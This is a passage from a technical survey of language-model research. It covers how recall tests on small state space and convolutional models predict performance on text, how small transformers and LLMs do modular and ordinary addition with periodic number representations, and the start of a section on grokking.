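*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used recall tests to improve state space models. These models process text from left to right and keep a fixed-size summary, called the state, which they update at every token. In one test sequence, "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the letters are keys and the digits are values. The final a is the query, and the correct answer is 2.

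A transformer can solve this with two attention layers. The first copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position of 2 also carries the label a, and the second finds the position with that label. A state space model cannot look back, so it has to store the pairs as it reads. H3, the layer Fu and colleagues designed, keeps the previous token in a short buffer and adds the outer product of the previous and current tokens to its state. If every symbol has a one-hot vector, the state is a table with a row and a column for each symbol. Reading "a 2" puts a 1 in row a, column 2, and reading "c 4" puts one in row c, column 4. The table also collects useless pairs such as (2, c), but these are in other rows. When the query a arrives, the model reads row a and finds 2. This is the same kind of memory as in the capacity proofs, except that the model fills it while reading instead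 of during training.

With 10 symbols and sequences of 20 tokens, two-layer H3 models answered 99.8 per cent of queries correctly, and attention answered all of them. Two older state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, scored 86 and 78 per cent, while guessing would score 25. Fu and colleagues then trained versions with about 125 million parameters on web text and compared their perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

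| Model | Recall accuracy | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 20.6 |

The design that solved the toy task came much closer to the transformer on text than the two older models did, but the toy task ranked those two in the wrong order. Keeping two attention layers made a larger difference than the choice of state space layer. With two attention layers, H3 reached 19.6 and Gated State Spaces reached 19.8, both better than the transformer, and the gap between them shrank from 3 points to 0.2.

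### From 10 symbols to 40

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) made the recall test harder to find differences that might not show up with 10 symbols. Their design, Hyena, combines long convolutions with gating. A convolution takes a weighted sum of earlier tokens' vectors, with each weight depending only on how far back the token is. Gating then multiplies the result, entry by entry, by numbers computed from the current token.

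They trained two-layer models of width 64 on recall sequences of 2,048 tokens. They compared the results with the loss of larger models after 5 billion training tokens on the Pile, a large collection of English text. Conv1d and AFT-conv are simpler convolutional designs.

| Model | Loss on the Pile | Recall, V = 10 | V = 20 | V = 30 | V = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyena | 2.59 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 85% |
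| Transformer | 2.59 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 82% |
| H3 | 2.69 | 92% | 60% | 13% | 10% |
| AFT-conv | 3.57 | 55% | 21% | 12% | 10% |
| Conv1d | 4.21 | 32% | 11% | 10% | 8% |

Poli and colleagues note that recall correlates with loss and suggest that such tests may predict performance at scale. Adding symbols made the test harder but did not make it a better guide to performance on language. Across only five models, the correlation between accuracy and loss is −0.998 with 10 symbols, −0.92 with 20, and −0.69 with 30 or 40. With 40 symbols, H3 does no better than AFT-conv, yet its loss on text is nearly as low as the transformer's.

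Crowded embeddings cannot explain why H3 fell from 92 to 10 per cent as the vocabulary grew. The models had 64 dimensions and at most 40 symbols, so every symbol could have its own axis. The task also changed with the vocabulary. If half the symbols are keys, going from 10 to 40 symbols raises the number of pairs to remember from 5 to 20, and the average distance between two appearances of the same key from about 10 tokens to about 40. Poli and colleagues point out that a larger vocabulary spaces the repetitions further apart.

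On this evidence, Hyena was at least as good as attention. After training on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, Hyena and a GPT-style transformer of 355 million parameters both had a perplexity of 9.8, and Hyena needed less computation.

### What the recall test missed

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) tested that conclusion by training 17 language models on the Pile. The models had between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters and covered five architectures, including attention, H3, Hyena and RWKV, a recurrent design that they show is equivalent to a gated convolution. Attention had the lowest perplexity at every size. The best alternative was 2.1 points higher at 70 million parameters, 0.6 higher at about 160 million and 0.35 higher at about 360 million. These results may differ from the earlier one partly because Arora and colleagues used a more modern transformer, which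 reached a perplexity of 9.44 at 360 million parameters.

To find out where the alternatives to attention did worse, Arora and colleagues separated out the tokens that a model could predict by recall. They counted a token as a recall token if it completes a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the same text. For example, one document mentions "Pixar Fest" early on, and when "Pixar" comes up again almost 500 tokens later, the attention model predicts "Fest" while RWKV predicts "would". They left out pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, because a model may have memorised those.

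Recall explains an average of 82 per cent of the gap in loss for H3, Hyena and RWKV at the three smaller sizes, with individual models ranging from 58 to 100 per cent. Each model's percentage is its extra loss on recall tokens, multiplied by their share of the text (6.4 per cent) and divided by its extra loss on all tokens.

| Model | Parameters | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
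| Attention | 73 million | 12.99 | 2.41 | 14.76 |
| Hyena | 72 million | 15.13 | 9.00 | 15.74 |
| Attention | 360 million | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Hyena | 358 million | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| Attention | 1.4 billion | 8.19 | 1.91 | 9.86 |
| Hyena | 1.4 billion | 9.65 | 3.43 | 11.01 |

On recall tokens, the smallest attention model beats a Hyena model about 20 times its size, with a perplexity of 2.41 against 3.43, even though the Hyena model was trained on five times as much text. The large Hyena does far better than the small attention model on all other tokens, and its recall is much better than that of the smallest Hyena.

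At 1.4 billion parameters, however, recall explains only 40 per cent of the gap, because Hyena was clearly worse on the other tokens too. Judging by the perplexities at that size, about 11 per cent of tokens counted as recall tokens, so the split between recall and other tokens may not match exactly between large and small models. The 82 per cent figure therefore describes small models and may not hold for larger ones.

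An experiment with added attention gives stronger evidence that recall was the problem. Arora and colleagues added attention to three layers of a simplified gated convolution model with about 360 million parameters, but only at tokens that had already appeared in the text. Perplexity fell from 11.01 to 9.54, close to the 9.44 of a full transformer. When they applied attention at random positions instead, perplexity rose to 12.94.

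Hyena's disadvantage at this size grew from about 2 perplexity points to 12 for token pairs that occurred just once in the training data. A model can store common pairs in its weights and predict them without recall, but it has to use the context for rare pairs. In the toy task, every sequence has new pairs, so the model can't memorise them.

### Many queries and 8,192 tokens

Arora and colleagues give three reasons why the older tests missed this weakness. Each sequence had only one query, the query always came at the same position, and the vocabulary had fewer than 50 symbols, which is smaller than the model's width. Ordinary text requires many recalls at varying distances, and its vocabulary is much larger than the model's width.

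Their replacement is multi-query associative recall. After reading "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2", a model might be queried on A, C, F, E and B, whose values are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. If each query is followed by its answer, the query A comes 10 positions after the key A, the queries C, F and E come 8 positions after their keys, and B comes 16 positions after its key. Attention handles all these distances the same way, by comparing tokens. A convolution has fixed weights for each distance, so its filters must cover every distance that might occur.

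In the experiments, half of the 8,192 tokens were keys and half were values. Each sequence began with key-value pairs, and every key appeared again later at a random distance. Two-layer attention models with a width of 64 reached perfect accuracy at all sequence lengths from 64 to 512. Gated convolutions got above 90 per cent only when their width was at least the sequence length.

The attention result is encouraging for transfer to large language models, because the trained models had 128 vocabulary tokens per dimension, compared with 70 in gpt-oss. Arora and colleagues' proof for attention uses one-hot tokens and a number of parameters that grows with V², but the trained models needed neither one-hot tokens nor nearly that many parameters.

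Recurrent models fail for a different reason. Their state has a fixed size, so they need more width to handle more pairs. Arora and colleagues prove that a gated recurrence of limited width needs a state whose size in bits grows in proportion to the sequence length. In their experiments, RetNet, a recurrent design from 2023, also needed more width for more pairs.

They then gave the task to two pretrained language models with 7 billion parameters, using each model's full vocabulary. Llama 2's perplexity on the recalled values stayed flat as the number of pairs rose from 16 to 256, while RWKV's rose steadily. So the new toy task reproduces a behaviour of real models that the old one did not show.

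### Was the small vocabulary to blame?

The new test changed the number of queries, their positions and the vocabulary size V all at once. Arora and colleagues kept V at 8,192 in all their training runs on the synthetic task. Those runs show that sequence length and the number of pairs matter a great deal when V is fixed, but not what the larger vocabulary contributed. In defining the new task, they name the need for several recalls at varying positions as the major difference. They raised V because it appears in their theoretical bounds and because language models have large vocabularies.

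A controlled test would change only the vocabulary size and keep the number of pairs, the distances and the number of queries fixed. The Hyena experiments varied the vocabulary size V, but the distances and the number of pairs changed with it.

Later work suggests that the vocabulary was the less important omission. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) adopted the multi-query task but returned to vocabularies of 16 to 128 symbols, in models of width 128. Each symbol could again have its own axis, but the scores were still informative about performance on text.

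That study used six tasks. Three tested recall: a plain version, one with keys and values several tokens long, and one with irrelevant tokens mixed in. The others tested selective copying, compressing a sequence into one vector, and memorising a fixed table. Poli and colleagues tested 21 small architectures on all six tasks at several levels of difficulty. They gave all the models without attention the same total state size so that none could win just by having a larger state.

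They also trained more than 500 language models on the Pile, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each architecture and computing budget, they estimated the lowest perplexity that any combination of model size and amount of training data could reach. Among successive versions of Hyena, those with higher average scores on the small tasks had lower perplexity at every budget. The same was true when they compared Mamba, a newer recurrent design, with a version that included attention layers.

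The correlation was noisier across architecture families. This makes it less useful for judging whether a new kind of layer can replace attention, a question to which the Hyena test gave the wrong answer. Small tasks appear to be better at showing whether a change improves a given design.

The memorisation task was the only one that used large vocabularies, from 256 to 8,192 tokens, and the only one whose scores showed no link with perplexity. Poli and colleagues think this is because all the architectures did about equally well on it.

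The vocabulary of the language model itself may matter more. When Poli and colleagues trained on single bytes, a vocabulary of about 256, the ranking changed, and the transformer had higher perplexity than the attention-free Hyena and Mamba at every budget they tried. Vocabulary size may not be the cause, because splitting text into bytes also makes sequences several times longer. But a ranking of architectures evidently depends on the tokenizer as well as on the language.

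### Recall as too easy a test

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, accepts small artificial tasks as tests but rejects recall because small, shallow models solve it easily. In one experiment, a two-layer transformer of width 16 copied 500 tokens perfectly. Allen-Zhu argues that a useful test should require a model to do several steps of reasoning internally, without writing them out.

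One of the five proposed tasks, Depo, can require several recalls in sequence. For example, if the input lists the links a→c, c→d, d→b and b→a in random order, a query for the symbol two steps after a has the answer d, because a leads to c and c leads to d. Ordinary recall is the one-step case, and the hardest version requires 16 steps.

Depo also has small vocabularies, with 50 tokens in one version and four in the other. In the four-token version, each item in the chain has a name of five to seven tokens, which allows 21,504 different names. A model has to combine the tokens of a name before it can look the name up, much as a language model has to combine the fragments of a word. A test can therefore include many distinct items with multi-token names without needing a large vocabulary or embedding table.

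The experiments led to a small addition to existing architectures, which Allen-Zhu calls a Canon layer. It adds a weighted sum of the vectors at the current position and the three before it:

new hₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃.

Here hₜ is the vector at position t, the w's are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The model then no longer needs attention just to pass information to the next token. Canon layers add about half a per cent to the parameters of a model the size of the smallest GPT-2. On the 50-token version of Depo, a standard transformer scored near zero on four-step questions, while the same transformer with Canon layers got more than half of the eight-step questions right.

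Allen-Zhu checked the findings by training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text, and several held. Adding Canon layers raised Gated Linear Attention, a weak recurrent design, to the level of the stronger Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet. Mamba2 already contains a short convolution that resembles a Canon layer. Removing that convolution lowered Mamba2 to the level of plain Gated Linear Attention, as it had on the artificial tasks.

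The experiments did not really test the claim about reasoning depth, because all the 1.3-billion-parameter models failed even two-step questions, such as working out a person's birth year from the statement that they were born in the same year as someone else. Changing the random seed also shifted benchmark scores by 2 to 4 percentage points, which is as large as many of the differences between architectures.

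At least one toy result may not carry over at this scale. Removing the short convolution from Gated DeltaNet ruined its performance on two of the five tasks, but Allen-Zhu reports that such differences may vanish in real pretraining, because training runs of this size are too noisy and the resulting models too weak at reasoning to reveal them. That may be right, but it means that a disagreement between the toy tasks and real text does not count against the toy tasks. Larger runs would be a fairer test, and Allen-Zhu reports preliminary results from models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, in which transformers with Canon layers clearly beat those without.

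Poli and colleagues also differ from Allen-Zhu on what a toy task should predict. They judged their toy tasks by how well these predicted perplexity, which Allen-Zhu considers a poor measure of ability because models such as Mamba can lower it early in training by memorising quickly and still reason badly.

### Recurrent and hybrid models since 2025

The weakness that Arora and colleagues found in H3, Hyena and the first RWKV models persists in newer recurrent designs. In Allen-Zhu's experiments, which a later revision extended to Gated DeltaNet, recurrent models did worse than transformers on retrieval-heavy tasks in real pretraining, even when both had Canon layers. On Depo, transformers managed eight steps and recurrent models managed four; in the harder version, transformers managed 16 and recurrent models managed four. However, the recurrent models stored about 40 per cent more facts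 in their weights than the transformers did.

Allen-Zhu's explanation, unlike the earlier one, is that small errors in compressing and retrieving information build up from step to step. The states of these models had far more room than the task required, so a shortage of memory was not the cause. If each lookup were 95 per cent reliable, for example, four in a row would succeed 81 per cent of the time, but 16 in a row only 44 per cent. Such an error rate would barely show in a single-step recall test.

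Some large models combine the two kinds of layer. Falcon-H1, released in May 2025, combines full attention with Mamba2, and Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, combines it with Gated DeltaNet. The small-scale studies had suggested such mixtures. Fu and colleagues needed only two attention layers to outperform a transformer, and Poli and colleagues found in 2024 that the best mixture with Hyena had attention in a quarter of its layers. The designs of the large models are consistent with the recall results, but they don't show how well the finished models recall. Allen-Zhu left hybrids out of the main comparison because mixing layers hides what each one contributes, but recommended them for achieving deep reasoning more efficiently.

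## Modular addition in small models and arithmetic in language models

Modular addition allows a stricter test of transfer than the recall tasks do, because researchers know the steps a small model takes to solve it and can look for the same steps in a language model.

### Adding angles modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer does modular addition by studying its weights. The model places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. A circle suits the task because an angle returns to zero after a full turn, just as a remainder returns to zero at each multiple of the modulus.

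The arithmetic is easier to follow modulo 7. Each step around the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so 5 lies at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. Adding these angles gives 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. This is correct, because 5 + 4 = 9, and 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

The model stores the cosine and sine of each angle, so it cannot simply add the angles. Its attention and feed-forward layers combine the stored values using two identities:

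cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here w is the size of one step around the circle, which at frequency k is k times the basic step. The output layer then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

With one circle, the wrong answers next to the right one also score fairly high. A second circle with steps three times as large separates them:

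| Possible answer to 5 + 4 modulo 7 | 2 | 1 or 3 | 0 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Sum | 2.00 | −0.28 | 0.40 | −1.12 |

The lead over the best wrong answer grows from 0.38 to 1.60, because the two waves agree only at the right answer.

A single circle barely separates the right answer from the closest wrong ones modulo 113. Because 113 is prime, every frequency spreads the numbers over all 113 positions, so some wrong answer always lies just 3.2 degrees from the right one and scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The trained model used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than 2.6.

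Waves of this form account for 95 per cent of the variation in the model's output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the model's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

Five circles take up only ten dimensions, so the vectors of the 113 numbers overlap heavily, even though the model had enough dimensions to make them orthogonal. The algorithm therefore doesn't need the width d to be at least V, and having more tokens than dimensions would not by itself prevent a language model from using it.

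Even this small task has more than one solution. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues named the method above the "clock" and found that some transformers use another, the "pizza". The pizza method adds the points for 5 and 4 instead of multiplying their sines and cosines, which gives a vector halfway between them, at 231.4 degrees. The feed-forward layer then has to double that angle, which again leads to the position of 2. Both methods put the numbers on circles, so finding circles in a model does not establish which algorithm it uses.

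### Numbers on a helix

Ordinary addition does not wrap around, so a language model also has to keep track of how large a number is. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. All three models represent each number from 0 to 99 as a single token. On sums of two such numbers, they were right 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of the time, respectively.

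Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at how GPT-J's internal vectors change as the number increases. Some components repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and another rises in a nearly straight line. They added a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base ten, and described the number a by nine coordinates:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spring, so this representation is called a generalised helix. In the sum 36 + 47, 36 is at six tenths of a turn on the circle of period 10, and 47 is at seven tenths. Adding these gives one full turn and three tenths, so the answer ends in 3. On the circle of period 100, the sum is at 83 hundredths of a turn, so the last two digits are 83. The numbers 83 and 183 have the same position on every circle, so only the line distinguishes them.

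A line alone would be enough for adding, but neighbouring numbers lie so close together on it that a small error gives the wrong answer. The circle of period 100 has the same problem, because 83 and 84 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle of period 10 and on opposite sides of the circle of period 2.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a prompt with the wrong first number and then inserted the vector for the right one. They measured how much this raised the score of the right answer. Next they inserted only the part of the vector that the helix describes, and compared the effect with that of a baseline made of the nine directions in which the vectors vary most.

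| Task | Whole vector | Helix | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix does better than the baseline on the first three tasks and worse on the last three. The last task requires no calculation, since the answer is a itself, yet the helix recovers only about two thirds of the effect of the whole vector. The model evidently also stores information about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

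Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm for addition, which they traced in most detail in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the number tokens.

The evidence for the helices is stronger than the evidence for the clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. If a model represents all numbers as helices, it will represent the answer as a helix whatever method it used to find it. They also found that the answer helix had a weaker causal effect in Llama-3.1-8B, and they acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods working together.

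### Where the periods come from

The toy model's five frequencies correspond to periods of 8.1, 3.2, 2.8, 2.7 and 2.2. The modulus, 113, doesn't favour these values. Because it is prime, multiplying every number by a constant turns one frequency into another, so all frequencies are equivalent for the task. Language models, by contrast, repeatedly use the same few periods, all of which divide a power of ten.

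Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that the periodic components come from pretraining on text. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-2 on sums of two numbers up to 260, and it answered 99.74 per cent of new sums correctly. When they trained the same network on these sums from random weights, it answered 94.44 per cent correctly. This network had learned no short-period components, and its wrong answers were often off by one.

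The smallest GPT-2 reached 53.95 per cent accuracy when trained from scratch. With number embeddings taken from a pretrained model and kept fixed, and everything else trained from random weights, it reached 100 per cent in each of five runs. So the periodic embeddings are very useful for addition, but a model trained only on addition did not learn them. Small transformers trained on modular addition do learn them, because sums wrap around in that task.

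The periodic structure in language models' number embeddings may come simply from how often people write each number. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of many language models, in older word embeddings, and in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. The count would have such peaks if people favour round numbers.

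A peak in the embeddings does not show that a model has learned anything useful about remainders. As a stricter test, Fu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read a number's remainder from its embedding. They scored it so that guessing gives 0 and perfect classification gives 100. They compared models of about 300 million parameters trained on the same 10 billion tokens of text. For remainders after division by 10, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had a stronger peak at period 10 but scored no better than guessing.

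Replacing every number in the training text with a random one, while keeping the overall frequencies, left the peaks in place but reduced the transformer's score to chance. Replacing the numbers in each document with a run of numbers from other documents reduced the score from 85 to 29. A model thus seems to learn remainders partly from the words around each number and partly from the other numbers nearby.

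The same test on published models shows how closely their number embeddings follow base ten:

| Model | Divided by 2 | by 5 | by 10 | by 3 | by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 34.3 | −7.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 |

Of the eight models tested, only DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, has embeddings that clearly show remainders after division by 7. Larger or newer models may therefore learn more than the decimal pattern.

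Fu and colleagues criticise earlier work, including the modular addition study and that of Zhou and colleagues, for treating peaks as evidence of modular structure. The criticism applies less to those two studies' conclusions about how their models calculate, because both also removed frequencies and measured the effect on the answers.

### One token per number, or several

The modular addition model has one token per number, which is not always true of language models. Llama 3 has a single token for every number from 0 to 999 and splits longer numbers into chunks of up to three digits. Gemma 2 and Solar Open split every number into single digits.

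Splitting numbers into chunks turns ordinary addition into a series of modular additions. In 12,847 + 5,286, the last chunks are 847 and 286. They add up to 1,133, so the model must write 133, which is the sum modulo 1,000, and carry 1. The first chunk of the answer is then 12 + 5 + 1 = 18. With single-digit tokens, every step is addition modulo 10, beginning with 7 + 6, which gives 3 and a carry of 1. A language model normally writes the answer from left to right, so it has to work out the carry from the last chunks before it writes the last part of the answer.

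Fu and colleagues tested the effect of tokenisation by training 300-million-parameter transformers from scratch on addition alone. When numbers of up to nine digits were split into three-digit chunks, the embeddings developed periods that divide 1,000, and the classifier identified remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. This happened with both optimisers they tried.

When every number and every answer was a single token below 1,000, the periods varied with the optimiser and the random seed, and the classifier did no better than chance. Fu and colleagues explain that sums that never exceed 999 are the same modulo 1,000 and modulo 1,111, so the data do not favour any period. In a further test on adding six-digit numbers, they changed only the tokenizer. The model learned the decimal periods with three-digit tokens but not with tokens of up to six digits.

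Fu and colleagues also changed the base in which they wrote the numbers. In base 15, the classifier could recover remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, but in base 16 it could recover none. They point out that addition modulo 10 splits into independent additions modulo 2 and 5, and addition modulo 15 into additions modulo 3 and 5, but addition modulo 16 cannot be split this way. Addition modulo 113 cannot be split either, because 113 is prime, yet the toy model learned clean circles for it, so the lack of a split can't be the whole reason for the failure in base 16.

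These experiments train models on arithmetic alone. A model trained on text also learns the decimal periods from the text, even for numbers that are single tokens. The number of tokens also does not fully determine how a model calculates. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, summarises work by Baeumel and colleagues that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds in language models, including some that encode a number like 347 as one token.

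### Estimates, last digits and rules of thumb

Zhou and colleagues found that their fine-tuned GPT-2 adds by separately estimating the answer's size and calculating its remainders. For 15 + 93, some layers raise the scores of all numbers near 108, and one feed-forward layer raises the scores of all even numbers. Removing the long-period components from the feed-forward layers cut accuracy from 99.7 to 35.9 per cent and produced errors of 10, 50 or 100. Removing the short-period components from the attention layers cut accuracy to 78.4 per cent and produced errors smaller than 6.

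Attention does most of the remainder calculation in this model, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark found that feed-forward layers do most of the adding in GPT-J. Even if both use circles, the two models seem to use different circuits.

Zhou and colleagues also examined errors made by models whose internal vectors they could not see. All of the errors from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 87 per cent of those from PaLM-2, were multiples of 10, so the last digit was right. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these models use periodic components too. But any method that handles the last digit separately, such as the one taught in schools, could produce the same errors.

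In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, splits addition in a similar way. One path estimates the size of the sum while a parallel path finds its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first path might estimate about 92, and the second finds that the answer ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

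The second path works partly like a lookup table, with components that respond to particular pairs of last digits, such as 6 and 9. A lookup table can give the same answer as adding on a circle of period 10, but it needs no rotation. It is practical for a language model because there are only 100 pairs of last digits, and text contains all of them many times. The modular addition model had to answer pairs it had never seen, so a table of the training examples would not have been enough.

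Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models add with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama-3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They identified the components of Llama-3 8B that matter for these tasks by swapping activations between prompts. When they held every other component at its average value, these components achieved 96 per cent of the full model's performance on the paper's measure.

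In each middle and late feed-forward layer, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for the arithmetic. Many of them respond to a recognisable pattern. On the prompt 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern.

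They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on prompts to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and it fell less on other prompts. Switching off neurons for several of the rules that applied to a prompt reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for unrelated rules.

These results show that the neurons matter, but they do not rule out the clock algorithm. The rule "the first number is even" is a pattern with period 2, and a rule about the last digit is a pattern with period 10. Most neurons in the modular addition model also respond to a single frequency, so any one of them, viewed alone, would seem to follow a rule about remainders. Identifying the algorithm requires examining how the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues describe periodic components as a partial view of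 the mechanism, and rules about ranges do require more than short periods.

Accuracy gives their account some support. The modular addition model answered nearly all unseen pairs correctly, as a general algorithm should. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B get about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, and all three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied do worse with larger numbers. But an exact algorithm would also make mistakes if its vectors were noisy. In work summarised by *Close enough?*, Štefánik and colleagues found that a model's arithmetic accuracy can be predicted from how closely its representation of the answer follows the expected waves.

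### Six months after August

Questions about months and weekdays are closer to the toy task because months and weekdays wrap around. Earlier research had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, and the modular addition result suggests that a model would add by moving around that circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model uses ordinary addition instead. When asked which month comes six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February.

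The evidence comes from moving activations between prompts. Feucht and colleagues took the part of the vector that carries the answer to the August question and inserted it into an ordinary addition prompt. The model tended to answer 14 and never named a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they produced different numbers after the swap. In the other direction, activations from 6 + 8 inserted into a months question made the model answer February. Across the months task, such swaps succeeded about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

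The swaps into addition prompts also raised the probability of 114. The numbers 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100, so a model that relied on these circles alone could not distinguish them. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not represent hundreds in these questions, where sums are always small.

The model's mistakes fit this account. Feucht and colleagues found that it was right every time the sum stayed within 12, but only 55 per cent of the time when the sum went past December. If it were adding on a circle of months, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. In many of the wrong answers, the model had computed the correct sum and then converted it to the wrong month. When asked directly for the remainder of a sum, which is the toy task, it did poorly for most divisors, including 7, 12 and 24.

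The model's method of computing the sum is more like the toy algorithm. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, 0.2 per cent of that layer's total, that the model uses both for ordinary addition and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other feed-forward neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

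These neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4, the period-10 group produces a vector at the angle for 2, the period-5 group also gives 2, and the period-2 group gives an even number. Combined with the longer periods, these results give 22. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two period-2 neurons, some of the probability moved to neighbouring numbers of the opposite parity.

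In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons multiply a reading from one number by a reading from the other. The angle-addition identities require such products, but Feucht and colleagues do not show that the neurons compute those identities. In ordinary addition, each of a neuron's two readings depends on both numbers.

Llama and the toy model may share an algorithm, in which both add on several circles at once and select the number on which the circles agree. Or they may share only a representation, which language models use for range estimates, lookup tables and conversions that the toy model never needed. The 28 neurons favour the first explanation for the addition step in Llama-3.1-8B. The second fits better for a complete answer, because the model also tracks size and, for months, converts the sum afterwards.

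The mechanism therefore carries over in part, but the quantitative details do not. The language model's periods come from the decimal system and can't be predicted from the toy model's frequencies. The two accounts of Llama's neurons may describe successive stages. The 28 neurons compute the sum in layer 18, while the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found extend through the later layers, where the model turns a sum into a token. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and did not analyse how it gets from 14 to February.

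## Delayed generalisation (grokking) and the embedding layer

The small model that adds numbers modulo 113 fits its training examples long before it can answer new ones. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described and named this delay. In their most extreme case, they trained a two-layer transformer on half of the table of results for division modulo 97, about 4,700 equations, and tested it on the other half. The model fitted the training half in fewer than 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely moved for 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only after nearly a million. At 512 equations per step, that many steps is about 110,000 passes through the training half.

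The delay depends on how much of the table the model is trained on. Power and colleagues found it when the training set was barely large enough to allow any generalisation. With larger sets, the two accuracies rose closer together. Weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the number of examples needed to generalise compared with most other settings, but the million-step run generalised without it.

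A small vocabulary makes these conditions easy to arrange, since experimenters can hold back most of the 12,769 pairs modulo 113 and repeat the rest thousands of times. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) point out in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* that pretraining a language model usually takes about one pass through the data. A model trained on each document once has little chance to fit its training set first and generalise later. But short phrases and facts recur across documents, so a weaker form of delayed generalisation remains possible.

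### One-hot inputs and learned embeddings

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) reports grokking in a network without attention or an embedding layer. The network takes two one-hot vectors, one per number, and has a single hidden layer whose units square their inputs. It grokked under plain gradient descent with no regularisation. Because the inputs are one-hot, the first weight matrix still acts as an embedding layer.

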